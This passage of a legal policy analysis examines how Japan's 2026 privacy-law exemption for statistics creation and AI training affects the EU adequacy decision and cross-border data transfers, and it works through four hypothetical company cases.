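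The exemption seems compatible with essential equivalence when companies use ordinary data to produce aggregate results, but it is much harder to defend when a company shares named health records to train a model whose users will make decisions about individuals. A challenger would therefore have a reasonable case against part of the exemption but a weak one against Japan's data protection law as a whole.

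### What could repair the gap

The PPC could remove most of the problem with a new Supplementary Rule. The simplest version would bar companies from using the exemption for data received from the EU. A milder version, like the wording of Rule 4, would allow aggregate statistics but not AI models. The PPC could also allow model training if the company removes names, tests for memorisation and offers Europeans a right to object, while still requiring consent for sensitive data.

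Many companies would lose little data under a complete exclusion. For example, a Japanese hotel chain with 2 million guest records, 60,000 of them from the EU, would lose 3% of its records. A company whose business is mainly European would lose far more, but it could still ask for consent.

Any such rule depends on companies knowing which records came from the EU, a concern the EDPB raised in 2018. The exemption makes this more important because it is meant to let companies combine data from several sources. If the hotel chain forgets to remove the EU records before sharing, the developer may train a model on them, and deleting the records afterwards will not reliably remove their effect. A good rule would therefore require the provider to check for EU data before sharing and to tell the recipient if any remains.

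The PPC's general rules could also help, since they will apply to everyone's data. The regulator said in July that requirements on governance, disclosure and security would help protect people's rights (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan's PPC prepares strict implementation rules after privacy law overhaul*). These requirements deal well with leaks and misuse but would not give anyone the right to refuse.

Changes to EU law could narrow the gap, because the Commission compares Japan with current EU law. If legislators adopted the Digital Omnibus clause on legitimate interest for AI, the two systems would be closer on ordinary data, and it would be easier to present Japan's exemption as a stricter or looser variant of the same policy. However, the Commission's version of the clause would also give people an unconditional right to object, which Japan lacks, so the systems could end up further apart on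 objection. The proposed exception for leftover sensitive data would not help justify deliberate training on hospital records in Japan.

### The UK and South Korea

The Commission has recently accepted a looser law in the UK, which kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU and then amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025. The Act introduced "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A company that needs data for one of these purposes no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's. The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions and confirmed that commercial research can count as scientific research.

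The EDPB asked the Commission to examine several of the UK's changes more closely, including ministers' new powers to alter the rules by regulation. On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed its adequacy decisions for the UK until December 2031.

The recognised interests resemble Japan's exemption in that the legislature has done the balancing in advance. The renewal is therefore evidence that the Commission does not consider case-by-case balancing indispensable. But the British list does not include AI training, and most of its purposes are plainly in the public interest. Health data still need a separate justification. The UK Act also defines statistical purposes much as Supplementary Rule 4 does. The result must be aggregate, and the organisation may not use it to make decisions about the people concerned. Japan's definition of statistics creation is broader than the British one.

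The UK decisions had an expiry date, so the Commission had to reassess the law and vote again. The decision on Japan continues if the Commission does nothing, which makes it easier for the Commission to leave a doubtful point unresolved.

South Korea is a more recent example. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced its statement on the first review of the Korean adequacy decision. The Board welcomed amendments that had made processing easier for companies while keeping protection essentially equivalent to the GDPR's. But Korea had also given people new rights, including rights to have processing suspended and to refuse certain automated decisions. Japan's 2026 Act gives people wider rights over facial-recognition data and children's data, but no new general right to keep their data out of statistics creation.

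### What the institutions have said about the 2026 Act

As of early December 2026, there is no known public assessment of the Act by the Commission, the EDPB or the European Parliament, though a little-noticed one may exist. Even if none exists, that would not imply approval, because the exemption does not apply yet and the PPC has not finished the rules that will define it.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) has discussed adequacy but not how the exemption affects it. In its Global Strategy of 1 April 2026, the PPC (2026) lists extending the arrangements with the EU and the UK to universities and the public sector as a top priority, and says it wants to conclude the talks early. The strategy does not mention the amendment, although the Cabinet approved the bill only six days later.

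The plan to extend the adequacy decision gives the PPC a strong reason to cooperate. The Commission suggested in 2023 that the decision might one day cover research and cooperation between regulators, and it can now ask for a rule on the statistics exemption in the same talks. Extending the decision to research institutions would also bring more health data under it, which would give the Commission more reason to insist on such a rule.

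The second item of each Diet committee's resolution addresses consistency with the GDPR. The lower house committee mentioned the GDPR alongside a request not to chill AI development excessively. A company could use that wording to argue that the PPC should not be stricter than European regulators. The upper house committee linked consistency to the meaning of statistics creation and to the protection of people's rights. If the PPC takes this seriously, it has to consider the GDPR's narrower idea of statistics.

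The two requests are in tension, because the lower house committee also asked the PPC not to interpret the term narrowly. Neither resolution mentions adequacy, but the PPC could satisfy both requests and protect the adequacy decision by keeping a broad definition for Japanese data and adopting a stricter one for European data in the Supplementary Rules. Japanese patients would then have less protection in their own country than Europeans whose records a Japanese company holds.

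### What the Commission is likely to do

For now, the 2019 adequacy decision remains in force, companies can rely on it, and no court has questioned it. The exemption will take effect by 16 July 2028, and the Diet has already fixed its basic terms.

The Commission will most likely keep the adequacy decision and ask for a new Supplementary Rule, as it did in 2023. The PPC has accepted this solution before, it would be a small burden for most Japanese companies, and both sides want to expand the arrangement. If the talks fail, the Commission could exclude data shared under the exemption, or only health data, from the decision. A full repeal seems very unlikely because the exemption affects only some uses of some data.

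A court challenge is harder to predict. The Court of Justice has been stricter than the Commission on transfers to the United States, and noyb has the experience and legal standing to bring another case. But noyb would probably need a concrete example, such as a Japanese company that trained a model on European medical records without consent, and no such example can arise under the exemption until it takes effect.

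A review in April 2027 would therefore give the Commission up to 15 months to agree on a rule before the new provisions begin. Last time, almost a year and a half passed between the review meeting and the final report. If the negotiations take that long again, European data could once more lack a specific safeguard when the provisions begin.

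## Cross-border flows: four cases

Until the Commission and the PPC agree on how to treat European data, companies that hold data in both the EU and Japan must work out for themselves which law applies to each step. The four hypothetical cases below assume that the statistics exemption has taken effect and that the EU's adequacy decision is unchanged.

### A German retailer and its Japanese affiliate

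A German clothing retailer sends the order histories of its 900,000 online customers to its affiliate in Osaka, which plans stock for the whole group. The affiliate wants to give the records to a Tokyo developer that is training a demand-forecasting model on several companies' data.

The GDPR applies to the retailer when it sends the records. The adequacy decision covers the transfer to Japan, but the retailer still needs a legal ground for sharing the data with another company. It will probably rely on legitimate interest, and it must tell customers that an affiliate in Japan receives their data. If the group already plans to involve the Tokyo developer, the retailer has to include that plan in its notice and in the balancing test.

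The affiliate in Osaka must follow the APPI and the Supplementary Rules. The developer is also in Japan, so the limits on onward transfer do not apply. However, Supplementary Rule 2 limits the use of the records to their recorded purpose, here stock planning. It is still unsettled whether the exemption overrides that rule. If it does not, the affiliate needs the customers' consent or another exception. Sharing the records without either would then be an unlawful third-party provision, and it would affect far more than the 1,000 people needed for a surcharge.

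If managers in Germany help decide why the developer should get the records and what it may do with them, the retailer may be jointly responsible for the sharing under the GDPR, even though the records are in Japan. A German regulator could then apply the balancing test and the right to object without first settling how the Japanese provisions fit together.

Customers who suspect that the affiliate has shared their data can ask it for the records it must keep of personal data it has given to or received from others. The European Commission's staff explain that Article 33(5) of the APPI gives people this right, but few customers in Germany are likely to know about it.

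The affiliate could avoid the dispute by calculating weekly totals itself and sharing only those. Under existing PPC guidance, a company need not list producing statistics as a separate purpose. *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状* (Itakura 板倉, 2026), a talk by a Tokyo lawyer before the government published the bill, treated whether that interpretation would continue as an open question. The retailer would be safer still if it calculated the totals in Germany, so that no customer's record leaves Europe. This would have little effect on a model that forecasts weekly demand, but more on one that learns which items people buy together.

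### A Tokyo developer and public pages from Europe

A developer in Tokyo with no office in the EU scrapes 40 million public web pages to train a language model for customers in Japan. The pages include German forums and a Spanish woman's blog about her depression.

The APPI applies because the developer handles the data in Japan, wherever the writers live. The exemption lets the developer collect the posts about depression without consent if it meets the conditions.

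Under Article 3(2), the GDPR also applies to a company without an EU establishment if it processes data about people in the EU in connection with offering them goods or services, paid or free, or monitoring their behaviour there. The people's nationality is irrelevant.

To decide whether a website makes an offer to Europeans, regulators look for signs such as prices in euros, delivery to EU countries or advertising aimed at European customers. It is not enough that Europeans can open the site. Selling a model only in Japan would not count as an offer to Europeans.

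Whether scraping counts as monitoring is less clear. In its guidelines on the GDPR's territorial scope, the EDPB does not treat all online collection of Europeans' data as monitoring. It considers the company's purpose, especially whether it goes on to profile people or analyse their behaviour. The French and Italian regulators found that Clearview AI monitored people because its database of faces let clients trace where a person had appeared online. Scraping a forum once to learn how German sentences work is not comparable, but returning to the same accounts every week to record how their owners' opinions changed would come much closer to monitoring.

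The GDPR therefore probably does not apply to the Tokyo developer, at least while it stays out of the European market. If it already planned a European launch when it scraped the pages, a regulator could argue that the training was connected with offering a service there. Italy's regulator applied the GDPR to training that OpenAI did before it released ChatGPT, when it had no EU office. The Rome court annulled that decision on other grounds. The argument is weaker if the developer decides to enter Europe only later. Even then, the GDPR could apply to what it does with the training set and the model after the launch.

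Scraping may also fall outside the EU's rules on transfers, which are separate from the question of territorial scope. According to the EDPB, a transfer occurs only when an exporter subject to the GDPR sends data, or makes them available, to another organisation outside the EU. A crawler takes the data without anyone sending them. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case about a Swedish parish website, the Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page was not a transfer to every country where people could read it. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor and was not considering AI crawlers, so a regulator could still argue that a large platform makes its users' data available to foreign crawlers by knowingly admitting them.

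If scraping is not a transfer, the Supplementary Rules do not cover scraped data, so a developer would, oddly, have fewer obligations if it scraped a forum without permission than if it bought the posts. Buying a copy of a German forum's posts from the operator is a transfer. The developer must then treat posts about sexual orientation as sensitive data, even though sexual orientation is not on the APPI's own list, and use the posts only for the purpose of the sale. Neither requirement applies if it scrapes the same posts.

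### A Japanese drugstore chain and an American developer

A Japanese drugstore chain wants to give a California developer 5 million loyalty-card records to train a model that forecasts demand for medicines.

Under Article 28 of the APPI, a company normally needs people's consent before giving their personal data to a recipient abroad. It must first tell them which country the data will go to, how that country's data protection system differs in essential ways from Japan's, and what the recipient does to protect the data. The company does not need this consent if the PPC has recognised the country as providing equivalent protection, as it has for the EU and the UK but not for the United States. This consent is also unnecessary if the recipient has equivalent safeguards that meet the PPC's standards, for example under a contract.

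Article 28 also covers foreign contractors, so the chain could not avoid it by hiring the developer as one. But under PPC guidance that Watanabe cites, a cloud provider counts as neither a contractor nor a third party if, by contract and in practice, it does not handle the personal data stored with it. That would not apply to the developer, because training a model on the records involves handling them.

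Before the bill appeared, it was unclear whether the statistics exemption would also remove the Article 28 consent requirement. Itakura explained in February 2026 that this depended on where the drafters put the exemption, because the exceptions listed in Article 27(1) also apply to transfers abroad. The drafters instead wrote a special rule in Article 30-2, under which the chain can use the exemption for a foreign recipient only if the recipient has equivalent safeguards. The PPC secretariat's October paper adds that the chain must ensure that the protection continues and publish information about it.

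Watanabe reports that members of several parties in the Diet worried that companies linked to foreign intelligence services might use the exemption, or that Japan could become a "digital colony". The government replied that the exemption does not relax the cross-border rules. It also said it had no plans to limit access for companies from countries that do not give Japanese companies the same access.

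The exemption allows more data to leave Japan, even though the safeguards for data going abroad are much the same as before. The government's reply about the cross-border rules is correct but leaves out this important effect. Before the exemption, a suitable contract with the Californian developer would have satisfied Article 28, but the chain would still have needed its customers' consent under the ordinary rule on third-party provision. The exemption removes that consent requirement.

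Foreign governments may also gain access to the data. Asked about training on cloud servers abroad, Japan's government said that where this risk exists, a company needs either people's informed consent or contracts and supervision that can manage the risk. A contract cannot stop an American court from ordering the developer to hand over records, but it can require the developer to warn the other parties in the chain, contest the order where possible and delete identifying details early.

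Under the ordinary rules for such contracts, the company in Japan must periodically check what the recipient is doing and whether foreign laws interfere. It must stop sharing if the recipient can no longer maintain the protection. The PPC's guidelines give the example of a recipient that suffers a serious data breach and does nothing to prevent another. The PPC has not yet decided whether the same checks will apply under the exemption.

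If 40,000 of the 5 million records came from a German online pharmacy under the adequacy decision, transferring them onward would also require either the customers' informed consent or a binding arrangement that gives the data the protection of both the APPI and the Supplementary Rules. Certification under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), an international scheme that the PPC promotes, is not enough for European data, although it can satisfy Article 28 for Japanese data.

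A binding arrangement solves only the problem of sending the data abroad. If the exemption does not override the recorded purpose, the chain cannot share the German records for training at all. Removing those records, 0.8% of the dataset, would be much easier than resolving whether it does. The chain can keep its records of German tourists' purchases in its Tokyo shops, because it collected those data in Japan and the Supplementary Rules do not cover them.

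### A Japanese medical model on the European market

A Tokyo company trains a medical language model on the records of 3 million Japanese patients, which hospitals shared under the exemption. The company meets every condition in Japanese law. It then offers the model in Europe as an online service run from Tokyo and as a download, which a hospital in Munich installs on its own servers.

If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. If it retains some personal data, the answer depends on who runs it and whose data are involved:

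| Whose data | Online service run from Tokyo, with no EU office | Model installed by the Munich hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese patients in the training data | Outside the GDPR while the patients are outside the EU | Covered |
| People in the EU who appear in the training data | Probably covered once the company offers the service in the EU | Covered |
| Patients in Munich whose details doctors enter | Covered | Covered |

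The Munich hospital has more obligations because Article 3(1) applies to organisations established in the EU even when the people in their data have no connection with Europe. It would need a legal ground to store any Japanese patient's diagnosis in the model, and an exception under Article 9 because the data concern health.

The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models deals with models trained on unlawfully processed personal data. If the same company trains a model and then uses it, regulators should examine whether the two stages have separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the breach may count against it in the balancing test.

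The EDPB expects an organisation that uses another developer's model to check whether the developer broke the law, including where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when the use poses greater risks to people, so a hospital has to ask more questions than a company using a model to sort invoices. Regulators can impose remedies ranging from a fine to deletion of the training data or even the model.

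However, the EDPB was writing about breaches of the GDPR, which did not apply when the Tokyo company trained its model on Japanese records. The hospital can reasonably argue that there was no unlawful processing to discover. The opinion does not cover training that was lawful where it took place but would have failed the GDPR's tests.

This argument is of limited help to the hospital, which still needs its own legal ground for any personal data in the model. The balancing test considers what people could expect, and patients in Osaka who were never asked or individually informed could hardly expect a hospital in Munich to hold traces of their records. An even bigger problem is that no Article 9 exception obviously applies. The hospital's best protection is convincing evidence that the model does not retain personal data, which the developer would have to provide.

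The Japanese conditions would produce some useful documents for the hospital's check. The public notices name the hospitals that supplied the records and describe the model, and the written agreements record the basis for sharing. The hospital should also ask whether the training set included data received from the EU. If it did, the developer may have breached the Supplementary Rules, and the argument that the training was lawful in Japan would no longer hold.

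The online service raises fewer questions about Japanese patients but more about its users. When a clinic in Vienna enters a patient's details, it transfers data to Japan and can rely on the adequacy decision. When a private individual asks the service about a rash, the EDPB does not consider this a transfer because the person sends the data directly. The GDPR still applies because the company offers the service in the EU. Without an EU office, the company cannot use the one-stop-shop, so each national regulator can act against it separately. In January 2025, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the Chinese company replied that European law did not apply to it.

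### If adequacy were suspended or narrowed

If the Commission suspended the adequacy decision, European companies could still send data to Japan but would need another legal tool for each transfer. Most would use standard contractual clauses, a model contract that the Commission last rewrote in 2021. Corporate groups could instead adopt binding internal rules, which a regulator must first approve. Exceptions such as explicit consent or the performance of a contract can cover a hotel booking in Kyoto, but they are unsuitable for regular bulk transfers.

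The standard clauses would settle the German retailer's case more clearly than the adequacy decision does. The recipient may generally use the data only for the purposes stated in the contract. The clauses also treat sharing with another company in the same country as an onward transfer, so the Tokyo developer would have to accept the clauses or give comparable guarantees. The statistics exemption would not release the affiliate from the contract, because it permits sharing but does not require it. Customers could enforce many of the clauses themselves.

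Before using the clauses, the companies must carry out a transfer assessment, which the Court of Justice required in its 2020 judgment on data transfers to the United States. They examine whether Japanese law or practice, particularly government access to data, would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. If so, they must add protection such as encryption, or not send the data.

The Commission has already assessed the Japanese government's access to personal data for its adequacy decision, and companies could reuse much of that assessment. But the Commission relied in part on a complaints procedure, supervised by the PPC, for people whose data reached Japan under the decision. If the Commission suspended the decision, companies would have to find out whether the procedure still covered new transfers.

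A retailer with one affiliate could manage the paperwork, but a European market-research firm with 300 Japanese clients would need 300 contracts, and smaller firms might stop sending data. If the Commission excluded only health data, companies would instead have to separate it from the rest, which is difficult when a drugstore's ordinary purchase records can reveal an illness.

The Personal Information Protection Commission is working on model contracts and wants to compare them with the EU's clauses. The model contracts would help Japanese companies meet Article 28 when they send data abroad. They would not replace the EU's clauses for data coming from Europe unless the EU approved them for that purpose.

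### What the trade agreement secures

A protocol to the EU-Japan Economic Partnership Agreement, in force since July 2024, also sets rules on data flows. In general, neither side may require companies to store or process data on its own territory, forbid them to store or process it on the other's, or require government approval before data is transferred. There are exceptions for legitimate public policy objectives and for security.

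These rules protect companies against measures such as a law requiring all customer data to stay on servers in Germany, but they do not guarantee adequacy. The protocol lets each side restrict transfers to protect personal data, as long as its law provides generally available ways to transfer data. The GDPR provides standard contractual clauses, so Japan would have a weak case under the agreement if the Commission suspended adequacy. Only governments can bring disputes under the agreement, so a Japanese affiliate that lost access to European data could not sue under it.

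### Data going from Japan to Europe

Japan's recognition of the EU, adopted on the same day as the EU's adequacy decision in 2019, covers data sent from Japan to the EU. A Japanese company does not need Article 28 consent to give data to a recipient in the EU, but it still has to satisfy the domestic rule on third-party provision, with consent or an exception. The two decisions are legally separate, so Japan's would not end automatically if the Commission suspended its own, although the PPC would probably reconsider it.

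The recognition does little for a hospital in Osaka that wants to give patient records to a developer in Paris under the statistics exemption. The hospital may be able to send the records lawfully without patients' consent, but the GDPR applies to the developer as soon as it receives them. The developer needs a legal ground and an Article 9 exception, and its duty to inform people covers the Japanese patients. A competitor in Tokyo could train on the same records without meeting these requirements. European developers therefore gain less from Japan's exemption than Japanese or American ones, even though Japan trusts European data protection more than American.

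Watanabe summarises the Act as requiring equivalent safeguards from foreign recipients and mentions no exception for recognised countries. The PPC should confirm whether a developer in Paris needs a contract for this purpose as well.

### Japan's planned security notice

The statistics exemption makes sharing data easier, but another part of the Japanese government plans to make it harder to share large sensitive datasets. Kyodo News reported the plan in October 2026, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). Organisations with large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the government before passing it to a third party. The government aims to submit the plan to the Diet in 2027 as an amendment to its economic security law.

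The duty would depend on how much data an organisation holds. It would probably cover several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, and would also apply when they store data with an outside cloud provider or data centre. The government is considering a system for deciding whether a transfer may go ahead, mainly on national security grounds. An expert panel was due in late October to begin discussing the plan, including penalties for evading the duty.

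The government fears that hostile actors abroad could use AI to search such datasets for material to spy on or blackmail people, including those involved in important decisions. Its list of sensitive data therefore includes medical histories, genetic data and biometrics, but also location data and financial transactions, which the APPI does not class as sensitive.

If the Diet passes the bill in this form, a large hospital might not need its patients' consent to share their records with an American developer, but it might have to notify the government. Officials might block the transfer for security reasons, but patients would gain no right to object. A power to block transfers to Europe could conflict with the trade agreement's rule against prior approval, in which case Japan would presumably rely on the security exception.
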